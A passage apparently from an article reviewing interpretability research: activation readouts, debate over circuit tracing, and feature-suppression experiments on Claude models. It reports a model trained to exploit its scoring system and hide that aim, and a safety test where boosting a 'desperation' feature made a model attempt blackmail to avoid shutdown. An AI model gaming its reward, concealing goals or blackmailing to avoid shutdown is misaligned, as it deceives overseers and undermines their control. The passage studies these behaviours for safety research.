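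Reading intermediate steps suits these priorities because it can help even when the circuit hasn't been traced. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions suggested that the model was giving too much weight to the user's supposed native language. This led the researchers to search for and find training examples in which the prompt had been translated but the answer had not.

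Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested the lens on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored it, and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the model's readouts even for unrelated requests such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a comparison model's readouts. The reviewer was impressed, but expects the lens to be more useful for generating hypotheses than for confirming them.

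### The case for continuing with circuits

Critics of Google DeepMind's change of direction think it will distort what researchers learn. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* points out that interpretability methods have to compete on practical tasks with methods that need fewer resources and don't use the model's internals. Research then continues only on the methods that win that comparison, which may not be the ones that produce understanding. The same post criticises natural language autoencoders because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and because the verbaliser may make up the thoughts that people want to monitor.

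A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues more broadly that it may be nearly impossible to predict how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the effects of their theories before developing them, especially if they had considered only plans that would produce results within ten years. This is a reason to keep some research free of practical targets, though it doesn't show that studying circuits in particular will be worth the effort. Tigges and colleagues' finding that most neurons in one large model have a single main role is more relevant to that question, because it challenges the view that models are too messy to understand.

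Circuits can also help with the practical aims. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a Claude model for the colour of grass and found two features that seemed to represent green. They were active on similar texts and promoted similar words, but suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. This is because the first influences later features for naming colours, and the second influences later features for writing colour codes. As expected, suppressing the second feature changed the model's answer when the question was about the code for green.

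The same thing happened in a safety test in which a model can resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Several features seemed to represent desperation, but only one had connections that suggested acting on that desperation. Strengthening that feature made Claude Haiku 4.5 attempt blackmail, while strengthening the others did not.

To see how far this generalises, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and guessing averages 0.5, the right feature scored 0.446 when they gave Opus the texts that activate each feature and the words it promotes. Adding the later features that each one influences improved the score to 0.355.
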